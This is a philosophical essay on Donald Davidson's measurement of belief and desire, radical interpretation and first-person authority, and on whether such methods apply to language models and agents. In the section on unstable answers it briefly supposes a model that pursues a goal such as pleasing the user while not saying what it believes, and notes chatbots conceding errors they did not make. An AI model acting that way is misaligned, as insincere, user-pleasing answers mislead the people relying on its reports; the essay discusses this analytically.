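Davidson, Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel then tested the theory on 19 male students who had signed up for jobs such as stapling at a dollar an hour. When a student arrived, the experimenters offered to let him gamble with his two dollars of wages instead. If he lost everything early, he would have to staple for the rest of the two hours without pay. Only one person turned the offer down. The full results appeared in the 1957 book *Decision Making*.

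The experimenters struggled to find an event that people would treat as having even odds. Most people preferred betting on one side of a coin, and odd and even numbers on ordinary dice worked no better. Eventually the experimenters had a die made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. All 19 students treated the two syllables as equally likely, to within a cent.

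The experimenters gave a loss of 4 cents a utility of −1 and a gain of 6 cents a utility of 1. They then looked for the amounts that each student valued at −5, −3, 3 and 5. Because winning or losing several times in a row affected people's choices, at this stage each student made all his choices before anyone rolled the dice. The theory also predicted some of the choices, so the results could have contradicted it. For example, one student chose between an even chance of losing 4 cents or winning some amount x and an even chance of winning 6 or 11 cents. Someone who cared only about average payoff would switch to the first gamble when x passed 21 cents. This student switched between 14 and 18 cents, as his utilities implied he would.

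The predictions held for 15 of the 19 students, and for 12 of those 15, utility was not proportional to money. The experimenters measured eight students again days or weeks later, and seven gave substantially the same answers. Of the four students for whom the predictions failed, two were reluctant to gamble their pay at all. The other two were tense, asked for advice and commented that they lacked a system.

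To measure degrees of belief, Davidson and colleagues used a die with two rounded ends, so that it could land on only four sides, each with a true probability of 0.25. They tested seven students, and five gave consistent results when the sums of money changed. Four of these five acted as if the probability of a side was below 0.25, including one who acted as if it was between 0.17 and 0.18. Davidson and colleagues attached little importance to these figures, which came from so few people. But the experiment showed that one can measure a degree of belief from choices, without first assuming that money has a fixed value, and find that it differs from the true odds.

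The conditions were unusually favourable, since the bets were for a few cents on dice designed to mean nothing to anyone. The method also assumed that a student who preferred one option would keep preferring it throughout the session. Davidson and Marschak (1958) noted in a follow-up, *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, that people don't always make the same choice when given the same options, and they tested a theory that allows for this variation.

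According to Lepore and Ludwig (2004), Davidson drew two lessons from this work: that a few conditions on a simple concept such as preference can define a powerful structure, and that the formal theory has no empirical content until someone decides what evidence to apply it to. He later approached the theory of meaning in the same way.

He also came to see that these experiments depend on an untested assumption, that the subject understands the words describing the options in the same way as the experimenter. In the game with the four-sided die, a student could bet on one syllable or on "the field", meaning any of the other three. A student who misunderstood "the field" would have made choices that seemed to reveal an odd degree of belief. Davidson's radical interpreter can't rule this out by asking, because she doesn't yet know what any of the speaker's words mean.

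### From gambles to sentences

In "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980), Davidson set out to find a speaker's meanings, degrees of belief and utilities together. He had previously started from the attitude of holding a sentence true, which is all or nothing and has no direct connection with action. An interpreter needs degrees because, to find out what a speaker means by a theoretical word, she must know what the speaker counts as evidence for applying it. She can see this from how the speaker's confidence in one sentence rises or falls with confidence in another.

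Ramsey's gambles were no use for this purpose. A gamble links an event to a prize, as in "If the coin lands heads, you win a horse." The interpreter can't tell that a speaker takes a sentence to offer such a link until she understands much of the speaker's language. She would also have to know that the speaker doesn't care how the coin lands apart from the prize, and that the thought of the horse doesn't affect how likely the speaker thinks heads is.

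The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of decision theory that still involves risk but doesn't require an experimenter to set up bets. In his theory, agents have preferences between propositions, and each proposition has both a probability and a desirability, Jeffrey's counterpart of utility. A proposition's desirability is the average value of the ways it might be true, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. For example, the desirability of buying a lottery ticket is the weighted average of the values of its possible results.

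Propositions are still a problem, because an interpreter who knows which proposition a speaker prefers already knows what the speaker's sentence means. Davidson replaced propositions with uninterpreted sentences, and his basic evidence is that a speaker would rather have one sentence be true than another. Kurt might prefer that "Der Kaffee ist fertig" be true rather than "Es regnet", and an interpreter could in principle discover this before knowing that the first sentence is about coffee.

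Davidson admits that preferring a sentence true is a complicated psychological attitude, and that someone testing the theory would have to devise a way to detect it. He answers that we could recognize a bad test because the preferences it recorded would not fit the theory and would produce no intelligible interpretation. This is a reasonable way to correct a first guess, but the interpreter still needs a way to make that guess.

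### Finding the logical words

To use Jeffrey's method, an interpreter needs to know how sentences combine through words such as "not", "and" and "or", but not what the simple sentences mean. The interpreter must therefore first identify these logical words from preferences alone.

The interpreter can use a tautology, such as "It will rain or it won't", as a neutral point, because it is true whatever happens and so its truth is neither good nor bad news. If a speaker prefers the truth of "It will rain" to the truth of a tautology, then rain would be better than what the speaker expects on average, and the absence of rain must be worse than average. A sentence and its negation therefore can't both be better than a tautology, or both be worse.

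Davidson applied this to a single logical connective, the stroke, where "s | t" means that s and t are not both true. So "s | s" means "not s", and one can build "and" and "or" from more strokes. One can also build a tautology. If a stands for "t | u", then "a | (a | a)" means that a and not-a are not both true, which always holds.

Suppose the interpreter suspects that an unknown sign is the stroke. For any sentences s, t and u, she forms "s | s" and the long compound above, and checks that the speaker never ranks s and "s | s" both above the compound or both below it. If the sign meant "and", "s | s" would mean the same as s, and the compound would mean "t and u". A speaker who preferred s to "t and u" would then rank both s and "s | s" above the compound, and the sign would fail the test. Davidson argues that if the sign passes for all sentences, and the speaker isn't indifferent between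 every "s | s" and every "t | t", it must mean "not both". His argument assumes that the sign is a truth-functional connective, meaning that the truth of the whole depends only on the truth of the parts.

The interpreter can then identify other logical words by comparison. For instance, if the speaker always values "nicht s" the same as "s | s", "nicht" means "not". No real interpreter could check every sentence, and real speakers make logical mistakes that the theory doesn't allow for. Davidson offered the procedure as a proof that the evidence would be enough in principle, and thought that real interpreters rely on many other clues.

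### Reading off a probability

The main rule connecting belief and desire in Jeffrey's theory is the desirability axiom. In Davidson's version for sentences, if the agent gives no probability to s and t both being true, and some probability to at least one of them being true, then

des(s or t) = [des(s) × prob(s) + des(t) × prob(t)] / [prob(s) + prob(t)].

Here des is desirability and prob is degree of belief. Now let t be not-s. The probabilities of s and not-s add up to 1, so the bottom line drops out. "s or not-s" is a tautology, and Jeffrey gives tautologies a desirability of 0. This leaves

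prob(s) × des(s) + prob(not-s) × des(not-s) = 0.

Solving for prob(s) gives

prob(s) = 1 / (1 − des(s)/des(not-s)).

If "It will rain tonight" has a desirability of 3 for a farmer and its negation has a desirability of −1, then prob(rain) = 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. The formula is based on the idea that people are more disappointed to lose something they were counting on. If two pieces of good news would be equally welcome to a speaker, but learning that one was false would be more disappointing, the speaker must have thought that one more likely. An interpreter can make this comparison from the order of the speaker's preferences before assigning any numbers. With further assumptions about how many sentences the speaker can rank, such comparisons yield a numerical scale.

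The formula gives no answer when the farmer doesn't care whether a sentence is true, because both desirabilities are then 0. But the axiom can still be used to measure her belief. If the neutral sentence is joined by "or" to a good sentence that can't be true at the same time, the combined sentence is less desirable to her than the good one alone. The more likely she thinks the neutral sentence is, the bigger the drop in desirability.

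Once the interpreter has probabilities for the speaker's sentences, she can look for their meanings much as she did with Kurt, using rises and falls in degree of belief instead of acceptance and rejection.

### Two sets of numbers for the same preferences

Jeffrey's theory has a drawback that matters a good deal for measuring belief. We can illustrate it with the farmer's numbers by dividing every desirability by (1 + 0.1 × des) and multiplying every probability by the same factor, where des is the original desirability.

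| Sentence | des | prob | New des | New prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will rain tonight | 3 | 0.25 | 2.31 | 0.325 |
| It won't rain tonight | −1 | 0.75 | −1.11 | 0.675 |
| It will rain or it won't | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both assignments satisfy the axiom. With the original numbers, 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0. With the new ones, 0.325 × 2.31 + 0.675 × (−1.11) = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, apart from rounding error. The new probabilities also add up to 1.

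The same is true of other sentences. The factor cancels whenever we multiply a sentence's probability by its desirability, so the top line of the axiom doesn't change. The bottom line is multiplied by the factor for "s or t". The order of preference also stays the same, provided that 1 + 0.1 × des is positive for every sentence, which means that every desirability must be above −10. The farmer would therefore have the same preferences whether her degree of belief in rain was 0.25 or 0.325.

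Preferences may not even determine which of two things she thinks more likely. Suppose "There will be a frost tonight" originally has a desirability of −1 and a probability of 0.3, which makes frost more likely than rain. After the change, rain is more likely, with a probability of 0.325 compared with 0.27 for frost.

How much the farmer's degree of belief in rain can vary depends on how high and how low desirabilities can go. If the best sentence in her language has a desirability of 5 and the worst −5, other factors of the same form can give her a degree of belief anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4. It is fixed at a single number only if desirability has no upper or lower limit.

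Davidson thought this looseness appropriate, and compared it to the way an interpreter can change the meanings she attributes to a speaker if she adjusts the beliefs to match. He is right that it does no harm in predicting choices, as long as one doesn't mix the two sets. Combining the new probabilities with the old desirabilities would give the tautology a value of 0.3. But the looseness matters if we want to know how likely the farmer thinks rain is. The two sets of probabilities don't differ only in their choice of zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, because both already run from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain.

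An agent's choices therefore measure its degrees of belief only if we also assume something about what it wants. Ramsey's method gives a single number because it assumes that a prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not the event happens. The Stanford experimenters could rely on this assumption because they had designed the dice and paid out in cents. An observer who sees only what someone prefers can't rely on it. Researchers who compare a language model's stated probabilities with its decisions need a similar assumption.

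One could also ask the farmer how likely she thinks rain is. Davidson would have expected little from her answer, because he considered degree of belief "remote from what can generally be introspected". He thought a theorist constructs it from simpler attitudes, such as preferences. He doesn't support the remark with experiments. Even an unreliable answer could be tested against her preferences. If the farmer says 32.5% for rain, that picks out the second set of numbers, and her preferences then imply 27% for frost. If she also says 30% for frost, at least one of her two reports doesn't match the beliefs behind her choices.

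## Whether Davidson's method applies to a language model

Davidson's interpreter can watch the farmer at work, or take Kurt into the garden to see how he responds to a sprinkler. Someone who exchanges typed messages with a chatbot has much less evidence. Davidson considered how much this matters in two 1990 essays, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation". He saw no reason in principle why a computer couldn't have beliefs, but he thought it would need much more than conversational skill.

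### What a typed conversation leaves out

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is the person. Good answers don't convince everyone that a machine can think. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that some people attribute language models' performance on complex tasks to human-like linguistic and cognitive capacities, while others attribute it to shallow pattern matching.

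Davidson simplified the game so that the interrogator talks to a single object and has to decide whether it thinks. If the object answers in fluent English and seems to know a lot about the world, Davidson accepts that this can't be an accident and that thought must be responsible, but the thought may be the programmer's. A programmer who understands English could link words to other words so that the machine always gives a sensible reply, although nothing connects its word "dog" with dogs. The interrogator can't tell whether this has happened, because typed messages show only how the machine's words are connected to other words.

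Davidson thought Turing's test was right to look at a machine only from the outside, though people often criticise it for this. His objection was that the test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed". An interpreter needs to see the machine dealing with things that she can also perceive, so that she can find out which of them cause which responses. The machine therefore needs some way of perceiving many of the things that people perceive, though its sense organs could be very different from theirs.

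Even this would not satisfy Davidson, because he thought that meaning also depends on the past. Suppose a man has learned the word "dog" entirely from cogs, Davidson's name for animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When the man first meets a real dog and says "That's a dog", Davidson thinks the man is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. Now suppose engineers give a computer a camera and program it to print "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in view. If the computer has had no past contact with dogs, Davidson sees no reason to think that it means anything by the sentence.

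Davidson accepted that if lightning struck a rotten log in a swamp and by chance produced an exact physical copy of him, the copy would have no thoughts, because it would have no history of dealing with friends or anything else. It would still seem to recognise his friends and would answer questions in what sounded like English. He didn't mind what a thinker was made of, and allowed that it could be silicon or reconstituted orange juice.

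### Why the program doesn't settle the question

Davidson argues that an engineer could not avoid interpretation by studying the program, because a program specifies which symbols the machine produces in response to other symbols, but not what any of them are about. He compares the engineer to someone counting animals who has forgotten the words "sheep" and "goat". This person can list the goats so far as animals 3, 9, 10 and 11, but can't use the list to work out whether animal 13 is a goat. An engineer might similarly list the physical states that have been beliefs about dogs, and still have no rule in engineering terms for recognising the next one. To find beliefs, the engineer would have to interpret the machine as we interpret people, by looking for attributions that make it largely rational. The same applies to a language model, whose developers can inspect every weight but did not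 write the rules it follows.

Davidson also thought that nothing could have just one belief. In his example, a computer shows that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. The computer doesn't know this, because it has no idea what flights and Tuesdays are, or where to find Turin. It contains the information, but we can't interpret it as believing anything until it has much of the basic knowledge that people have, and a range of desires.

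### Triangulation and the idea of error

Every response a speaker makes has a long chain of causes, so an interpreter who can see those causes still has to decide which one the speaker is talking about. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, gives the example of a woman watching television. The causes of her thought run from her eyes back through the light in front of the screen, the television set, the cable box, the station and a trouble spot in the Middle East, and ultimately to the Big Bang.

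Davidson's solution, which he called triangulation, is to add a second person. Two people who react in similar ways to a rabbit, and who also react to each other's reactions, form a triangle with the rabbit. They are talking about the rabbit because it is the common cause of their reactions. This narrows down what they could be talking about but doesn't always settle it. As Ludwig points out, when two people watch television, their reactions also have the light from the screen, the signal in the cable box and the Big Bang as common causes.

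In his later work, Davidson also used triangulation to argue that only creatures who communicate can have beliefs. He held that having beliefs requires the idea of error, that is, the idea that things may be different from how one takes them to be. Speakers need this idea to understand each other, because they must sometimes decide, as with the ketch and the yawl, whether a companion has made a mistake or is using a word in an unusual way. Davidson concluded that only creatures who communicate can have the idea of error.

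Davidson's conclusion is too strong. Communication is a good way to get the idea of error, but he doesn't show that it is the only way. Ludwig objects that someone alone could discover an error by relying on a calculation, running into trouble and checking the figures. A solitary person can also pick out one object as the common cause of many experiences, by looking away and back again or by touching what she sees.

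### A chatbot and an agent

We can apply these conditions to a chatbot that handles only text, and to an agent that also looks at images, runs programs and works on a task for hours.

Both have the breadth of knowledge that the flight computer lacked. Either can explain what an airport is and work out that someone who arrives on Wednesday has missed Tuesday's flight. Whether they have desires is less clear. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, observe that an agent's goals come from the user's prompt and each session begins without memory of earlier ones. The source of the goals seems unimportant, since employees also work toward goals that someone else set. The lack of memory matters more if we require beliefs and desires to last, though developers can partly make up for it by having the agent save notes. It doesn't prevent an agent from having a goal for the length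 of a task.

A text-only chatbot and its interpreter share very little of the world beyond the text of their conversation. She can paste in a poem, change a line, and see whether the chatbot describes the poem differently, but she can't do the same with a rabbit. An agent gives her much more evidence. She can show it a photograph of a rabbit, then one of a hedgehog, and see whether its answer changes. If the agent is repairing a program, she can delete a file and check how it responds when it next lists the folder. She and the agent then respond to the same missing file and to each other's remarks about it, as triangulation requires.

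If the agent gives the same answer to photographs of the rabbit from several angles and in different light, we can take the agent to be responding to the rabbit, since that is what the photographs have in common. The objection that it responds only to pixels is the television problem again, and it applies equally to people and the light on their retinas.

It is harder to say whether either system has the idea of error. A chatbot may write "You're right, I made a mistake" even when the user is wrong, so its apologies are poor evidence. A coding agent provides better evidence. Suppose a test of its code fails, and it traces the failure to an assumption about a file's format. If it then corrects other code that relied on that assumption, it is treating the assumption as something that turned out to be false. A thermostat corrects the temperature, but it doesn't identify a false assumption and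 revise what depended on it.

*Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that current models don't internally represent propositions as things that can be true or false, so truth can't constrain what they write in the way factual discourse requires. This could explain why chatbots make things up. But when an agent runs a test, the result does constrain what it writes next, whatever its internal representations are like. The agent behaves like something that has the idea of error, though a philosopher who requires more than the right behaviour can still deny that it has the idea.

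### Words without objects

The most disputed condition is a causal history with objects. A text-only chatbot has been trained on sentences about dogs but has never encountered a dog. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the general difficulty the symbol grounding problem. He asked how a system's symbols could have meanings of their own, rather than only the meanings that readers give them.

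Bender and Koller illustrated the difficulty in 2020 with an octopus that listens in on an underwater cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to imitate one of them in small talk. Then an islander describes a catapult she has invented. Bender and Koller think the octopus couldn't understand what a catapult is or predict how it works, because it has never seen anything on land.

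Goldstein and Levinstein reply that dogs do affect a chatbot indirectly, because dogs cause people to write about dogs and that writing shapes the model. Representation also doesn't always require direct contact. A falling barometer represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both. A clever enough octopus could also form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

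An experiment by Patel and Pavlick shows how much a model can learn from text about the way things are arranged. They gave GPT-3, a text-only model, grids of 0s containing a single 1, with a few examples of how to describe the 1's position. Even when the examples covered only north and east, GPT-3 could correctly describe positions to the south and west. It had apparently learned from text how the directions are related, and needed only a few examples to connect them with the grid.

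Davidson requires only that a thought about stars or squid "somehow" trace back to appropriate samples, so the connection can be indirect. But he also says that knowledge of dogs somewhere in a computer's history may not be enough, and admits it is unclear exactly what kind of history is necessary. A model trained on photographs is connected to dogs more directly than one trained only on text, so it comes closer to meeting the condition.

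Philosophers have a similar dispute about names. Steffen Koch argues that a model's names refer to things through chains of communication that lead back to the people who wrote its training data. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model belongs to these chains, but thinks its outputs can still be true or false in a derivative way, because of the intentions behind its design. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that the outputs have no meaning, but allows that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. A chain leading back to human authors can't explain how a name refers when a model makes it up for something new. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that we could explain this if models had beliefs, desires and intentions.

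The dispute over history casts doubt on the claim that models really have beliefs, but it makes little difference to measurement. Davidson's swamp double would behave as he would, so an observer could infer a degree of belief from its bets just as from his. If Davidson is right, that number wouldn't describe a real belief, but the observer could use it to predict the double's next bet equally well. A missing history would affect measurement only if it led a model to use words in ways the experimenter didn't expect, and she could look for signs of that in its other answers.

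### Philosophers who attribute beliefs to models

Several philosophers attribute beliefs to language models, or come close to it, without requiring everything that Davidson did. Cappelen and Dever go furthest in their 2025 book manuscript *Going Whole Hog*, which argues, in Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, that models can answer questions and make suggestions, and therefore have beliefs and desires. The manuscript takes no position on consciousness. Its argument depends on what counts as answering a question, since Davidson's flight computer also answers questions in a loose sense. The argument is much more convincing for a system that can also explain its answer and draw conclusions from it.

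Grzankowski and colleagues treat attributing beliefs to a language model as a reasonable default. If you had exchanged letters all your life with someone you had never seen, you would assume they had a mind, and you would need a good reason to change your view if they turned out to be a machine. They give representationalism as an example of an undemanding account of belief, on which a belief is an internal representation with the right role. Human belief may involve more than that, but they think such a state would still be mental.

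Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They find strong evidence that models represent the world internally, but leave open whether models act consistently enough to have beliefs and desires. Coding agents that make a plan, follow it and revise it when it fails are evidence that models do, but training may produce only a patchwork of tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt.

### The lookup table

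Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) contains a famous objection to judging thought by behaviour. Block imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a certain length, such as an hour. The machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the next line. It would pass Turing's test, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

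Nobody could build this machine. If a conversation allowed only ten choices at each of a hundred words, the list would need 10<sup>100</sup> entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. But Block's argument that good conversation doesn't guarantee thought requires only that the machine be conceivable. Davidson could agree with Block, since he never thought that conversation was enough to show that a machine thinks.

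A more realistic worry is that a language model memorises many answers and extends them with crude rules. Researchers can test for this by asking new questions. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small model that Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first the model got all its training examples right but did badly on new sums, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After much more training it did well on new sums too, and Nanda and colleagues found that it had developed a general method.

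Block's machine would give us reason to doubt that models really have beliefs, but it would be easy to measure, because its answers would fit together as well as a person's. Partial memorisation makes measurement harder. In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues note that models have given this answer even when the riddle said the mother had died. We shouldn't infer that these models believed the dead mother was the surgeon. They had matched the question to a familiar one, as people do when they are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the Ark and answer "two". An experimenter has to change a question enough to prevent this.

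### Unstable answers

A small change in the wording of a question can produce a very different answer from a model, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. If Kurt accepted "Es regnet" from a polite questioner but rejected it from an abrupt one in the same rainy weather, his interpreter would learn little about what the sentence means or what Kurt believes.

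One reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Goldstein defends this view with Harvey Lederman, and regards the search for a single set of beliefs for the whole model as misguided. On this view, the agents in two conversations can disagree just as two people can. Alternatively, the model may have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes. But an interpreter who can dismiss any inconvenient answer as insincere can make any theory fit. She would need separate evidence of insincerity, such as answers that shift towards what each user seems to want to hear.

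Grzankowski and colleagues add that people are inconsistent too. In some experiments, people judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. This is impossible, but we don't conclude that they can't judge probabilities.

Some inconsistency is therefore compatible with belief, but it still makes belief harder to measure. Treating each conversation as a separate agent doesn't solve this, because an experimenter who rephrases a question in a new conversation is then questioning a different agent. The size of the problem depends on how much a model's answers vary, which experimenters can measure.

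### Charity towards a system trained on human writing

When Kurt agrees with his interpreter about the weather, the best explanation is that he can tell when it is raining. A language model may instead agree because its training favours text that resembles what people write. A charitable interpreter may therefore be finding the beliefs of the people who wrote the training data rather than the model's own.

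In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that interpretation leads people to attribute too many mental states to AI models, because a coherent story about what a machine believes and wants can still be false. DeVita prefers neutral terms, such as a "B-state" that links a query and stored information to an output with a certainty between 0 and 1. This avoids claiming that models really have beliefs, but an experimenter would still have to find out the certainty.

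Grzankowski and colleagues argue that explaining a model's output by next-word prediction is compatible with explaining it by beliefs, though critics often say the first makes the second unnecessary. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" means solving a small problem in logic. The next-word explanation also fits any output, so we can't use it to work out which outputs to expect. Grzankowski and colleagues do accept that it may fully explain a model's reports of conscious experience, since the training data contain so many such reports.

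This is a good defence of attributing beliefs, but an experimenter still has to distinguish what a model takes to be true from what people usually write. She can do this by giving the model unusual information. Suppose a file lists an office as closed on Tuesdays and open on Sundays. If the model reads the file and books a delivery for Sunday, it isn't just repeating what people usually write about offices.

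Charity can also mislead an interpreter about a model's mistakes. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, she would ask what a person would think in the speaker's position, but a language model's position is very different from a person's. For example, models have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". In a person, this mistake would suggest an inability to count, but a model may receive the word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. The interpreter therefore needs to know what information the model received before she can judge which beliefs would be reasonable for it.

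## When a speaker's word about its own beliefs can be trusted

An interpreter who isn't sure what a model made of the text it received can ask the model, as we do with people. If Kurt says he thinks it is raining, we accept that he thinks so without waiting to see whether he picks up an umbrella. Davidson worked out speakers' beliefs from the outside, but he thought we are right to take Kurt's word. We presume that speakers are right when they sincerely say what they now believe, but we don't presume this of other people who say what those speakers believe. Philosophers call this first-person authority. Davidson tried to explain it in "First Person Authority" (1984), later included in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001).

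Davidson accepted that people can be wrong about their own beliefs, and that other people's evidence can show it. He also thought that a speaker's authority varies with the claim. Suppose a woman says she noticed that the house was on fire. She has special authority about whether she believed there was a fire, but not about whether there was one. Davidson calls the responsibility "mixed and complex" when it comes to how the fire caused her belief. These are much the same three questions that we asked about the umbrella, and the presumption fits the question of what the speaker believes best. It gives us a reason to trust "I believe it will rain", but much less reason to trust "I took the umbrella because I believed it would rain".

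### Explanations that Davidson rejected

The traditional explanation is that each of us can look into our own mind and nobody else's. Davidson objected that this only raises the question of why our view of our own minds should be clearer than our view of other people's.

Gilbert Ryle argued that we find out about ourselves the same way we find out about others, and are just better placed to observe ourselves. Davidson replied that he normally knew what he thought before he said or did anything he could observe. A. J. Ayer compared people to eyewitnesses of their own minds. But we stop trusting an eyewitness who turns out to be short-sighted or prejudiced, whereas we still give special weight to what people say about their own beliefs, even after they have been wrong about them.

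Many philosophers followed Wittgenstein in noting that we judge other people's beliefs by what they say and do, but usually state our own without evidence. Davidson agreed, but he thought this made it harder to explain why we trust what people say about their own beliefs, since claims made without evidence aren't generally more reliable than claims made with it. And if we say that Kurt "believes it is raining" because of how he behaves, but say the same of ourselves without evidence, a sceptic can ask whether the phrase means the same thing in both cases.

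### Why speakers usually know what they mean

Davidson looked to language to explain why speakers have authority about their own beliefs. Suppose he says "Wagner died happy", and he and his hearer both know that he holds this sentence true and that he knows what it means. It follows that he knows which belief he has expressed, while the hearer may not, because the hearer may have misunderstood the sentence.

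Fricke, in *Davidson y la autoridad de la primera persona*, sets out the speaker's inference and the hearer's side by side. Applied to Kurt, they look like this:

| | Kurt's interpreter | Kurt |
|---|---|---|
| What they know about the sentence | Kurt holds "Es regnet" true | I hold "Es regnet" true |
| What they know about its meaning | In Kurt's language, "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining | In my language, "Es regnet" is true if and only if es regnet |
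| What follows | Kurt believes that it is raining | I believe that es regnet |

The interpreter's second step is a hypothesis, and the sprinkler example showed how it could be wrong. Kurt's second step looks trivial because he uses the same sentence he is talking about.

This can't be the whole explanation, since someone can take the trivial step without understanding the sentence. *Davidson on Self-Knowledge* notes that a person who knows no Spanish can truly state that "Está lloviendo" means está lloviendo. Davidson therefore needed a reason to think that speakers generally understand their own words.

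He asks us to imagine two people with no common language who are left alone to learn to communicate. The speaker can only try to make himself understandable by using the same sounds for the same things when the hearer can see them too. If the speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, no dictionary or other speaker can show that he should have used another word. He may be too inconsistent for anyone to interpret, but if the hearer can interpret him, his words generally mean what he intends them to mean. An interpreter therefore has to presume that the speaker knows what he means. If the speaker also knows that he holds a sentence true, he knows what he believes.

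*Davidson on Self-Knowledge* calls this a transcendental explanation, because it starts from the fact that we can interpret each other and asks what must be true for that to be possible. The explanation doesn't require an inner faculty for observing one's own mind. It also doesn't make speakers infallible, since Davidson allows that a speaker may sometimes fail to make himself understood, and that we could then say he doesn't know what his words mean.

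### The twin brother

The main objection to Davidson is that he explains how we know what we mean, but not how we know what we believe. Ludwig (1994), in *First-Person Knowledge and Authority*, imagines having a twin brother who grew up with him, went to the same schools and spends most of his time with him. The brother understands Ludwig's words almost perfectly. If first-person authority came only from knowing the meaning of one's own words, the brother should know Ludwig's beliefs almost as well as Ludwig does. But most of what Ludwig thinks never shows in his behaviour, and the brother knows nothing about it.

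The problem remains even when Ludwig says what he thinks. His brother still needs some reason to believe that he is sincere, while Ludwig needs no such reason. Davidson obscures this difference by assuming at the start that both people know the speaker holds the sentence true. A speaker who knows this already knows something about his own attitudes, and that knowledge is part of what we wanted to explain.

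Fricke adds that nobody seems to go through the inference in the table before saying what they think, so it is unclear what kind of explanation Davidson is offering. Fricke also doubts that using words correctly is the same as knowing what they mean. *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics* (Gross, 2012) reports a further objection from a book by Lepore and Ludwig, who point out that an interpreter's need to assume something doesn't explain why it is true.

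I don't see a good answer to the twin, if the aim is to explain self-knowledge in general.

Davidson's argument establishes only that once we grant that a speaker has sincerely asserted a sentence, we can't suppose he is generally mistaken about which belief it expresses. It doesn't help us settle whether he was sincere.

### Searle's objection

First-person knowledge also seems to threaten the indeterminacy of interpretation, the thesis that several theories of what a speaker means can fit all the facts equally well. In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987), John Searle directed this objection mainly at Quine. Quine imagined a linguist who can't settle whether "gavagai" means a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life, and he held that the same problem arises in English. If so, there would be no difference for Searle himself between meaning a rabbit and meaning a rabbit stage.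 But Searle knows from his own case that there is a difference, so he concluded that the behaviourism behind Quine's thesis must be false. According to Gregory's *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, Searle added that if the thesis were true we couldn't understand it, because we would hear no real difference between the words "rabbit" and "rabbit stage".

In *Quine and First-Person Authority*, Hossein Khani replies that Quine couldn't easily give up his behaviourism, because it follows from his view that nothing changes in the world without some physical change. This explains why Quine would resist Searle's conclusion, but it doesn't show that Searle is wrong.

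Davidson gave a better reply, using a different example. We normally take "Rome" to refer to Rome and "is a city in Italy" to apply to cities in Italy. But an interpreter could take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" would be true in exactly the same circumstances under both interpretations.

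A speaker may object that she means Rome, not some area to the south of it, and Davidson agrees with her. She uses "Rome" and "the area 100 miles south of Rome" differently and would never swap them. But an interpreter who shifts every reference 100 miles south also distinguishes them, because he takes the second phrase to refer to a place 200 miles south of Rome. Her knowledge that the two phrases differ therefore fits both interpretations. Gregory makes a similar point about Searle, who on this view has discovered only that he takes his own language at face value.

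Gross helps explain how indeterminacy and first-person authority could both be true. The evidence available to an interpreter might settle everything there is to know about what a speaker means, even if she knows it without using that evidence.

These replies show that Davidson doesn't contradict himself, but they may not satisfy Searle, who thinks he knows that he means rabbits and not merely that he uses two words differently. Smith (2006), in *Davidson, Interpretation and First-Person Constraints on Meaning*, raises a related worry, that a theory could fit a speaker's behaviour and still conflict with how she would interpret her own words. The dispute changes little for someone trying to interpret a speaker, because if Kurt insists that he means rabbits and not rabbit stages, his interpreter has to interpret that sentence too.

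### Three accounts of how we know our beliefs

Smith, in *On Knowing One's Own Language*, says that an account of self-knowledge has to explain two things that are hard to combine: we usually know what we think without looking for evidence, but other people's evidence can show that we are wrong. Philosophers have offered several accounts besides Davidson's.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich defended a modern version of the inner-sense theory in *Mindreading* (2003). They propose a mechanism that takes a belief, such as that it is raining, puts "I believe that" in front of it, and stores the result as a new belief. This gives a simple answer to Davidson's question about why we know our own beliefs better than other people's, because the mechanism is connected only to our own. But such a mechanism could break down. Sydney Shoemaker objected that inner-sense theories therefore allow a rational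 person to have ordinary beliefs and no way to learn of them except by observing their own behaviour, which he thought impossible. It is easy to imagine a machine in that position, though it does sound strange for a person.

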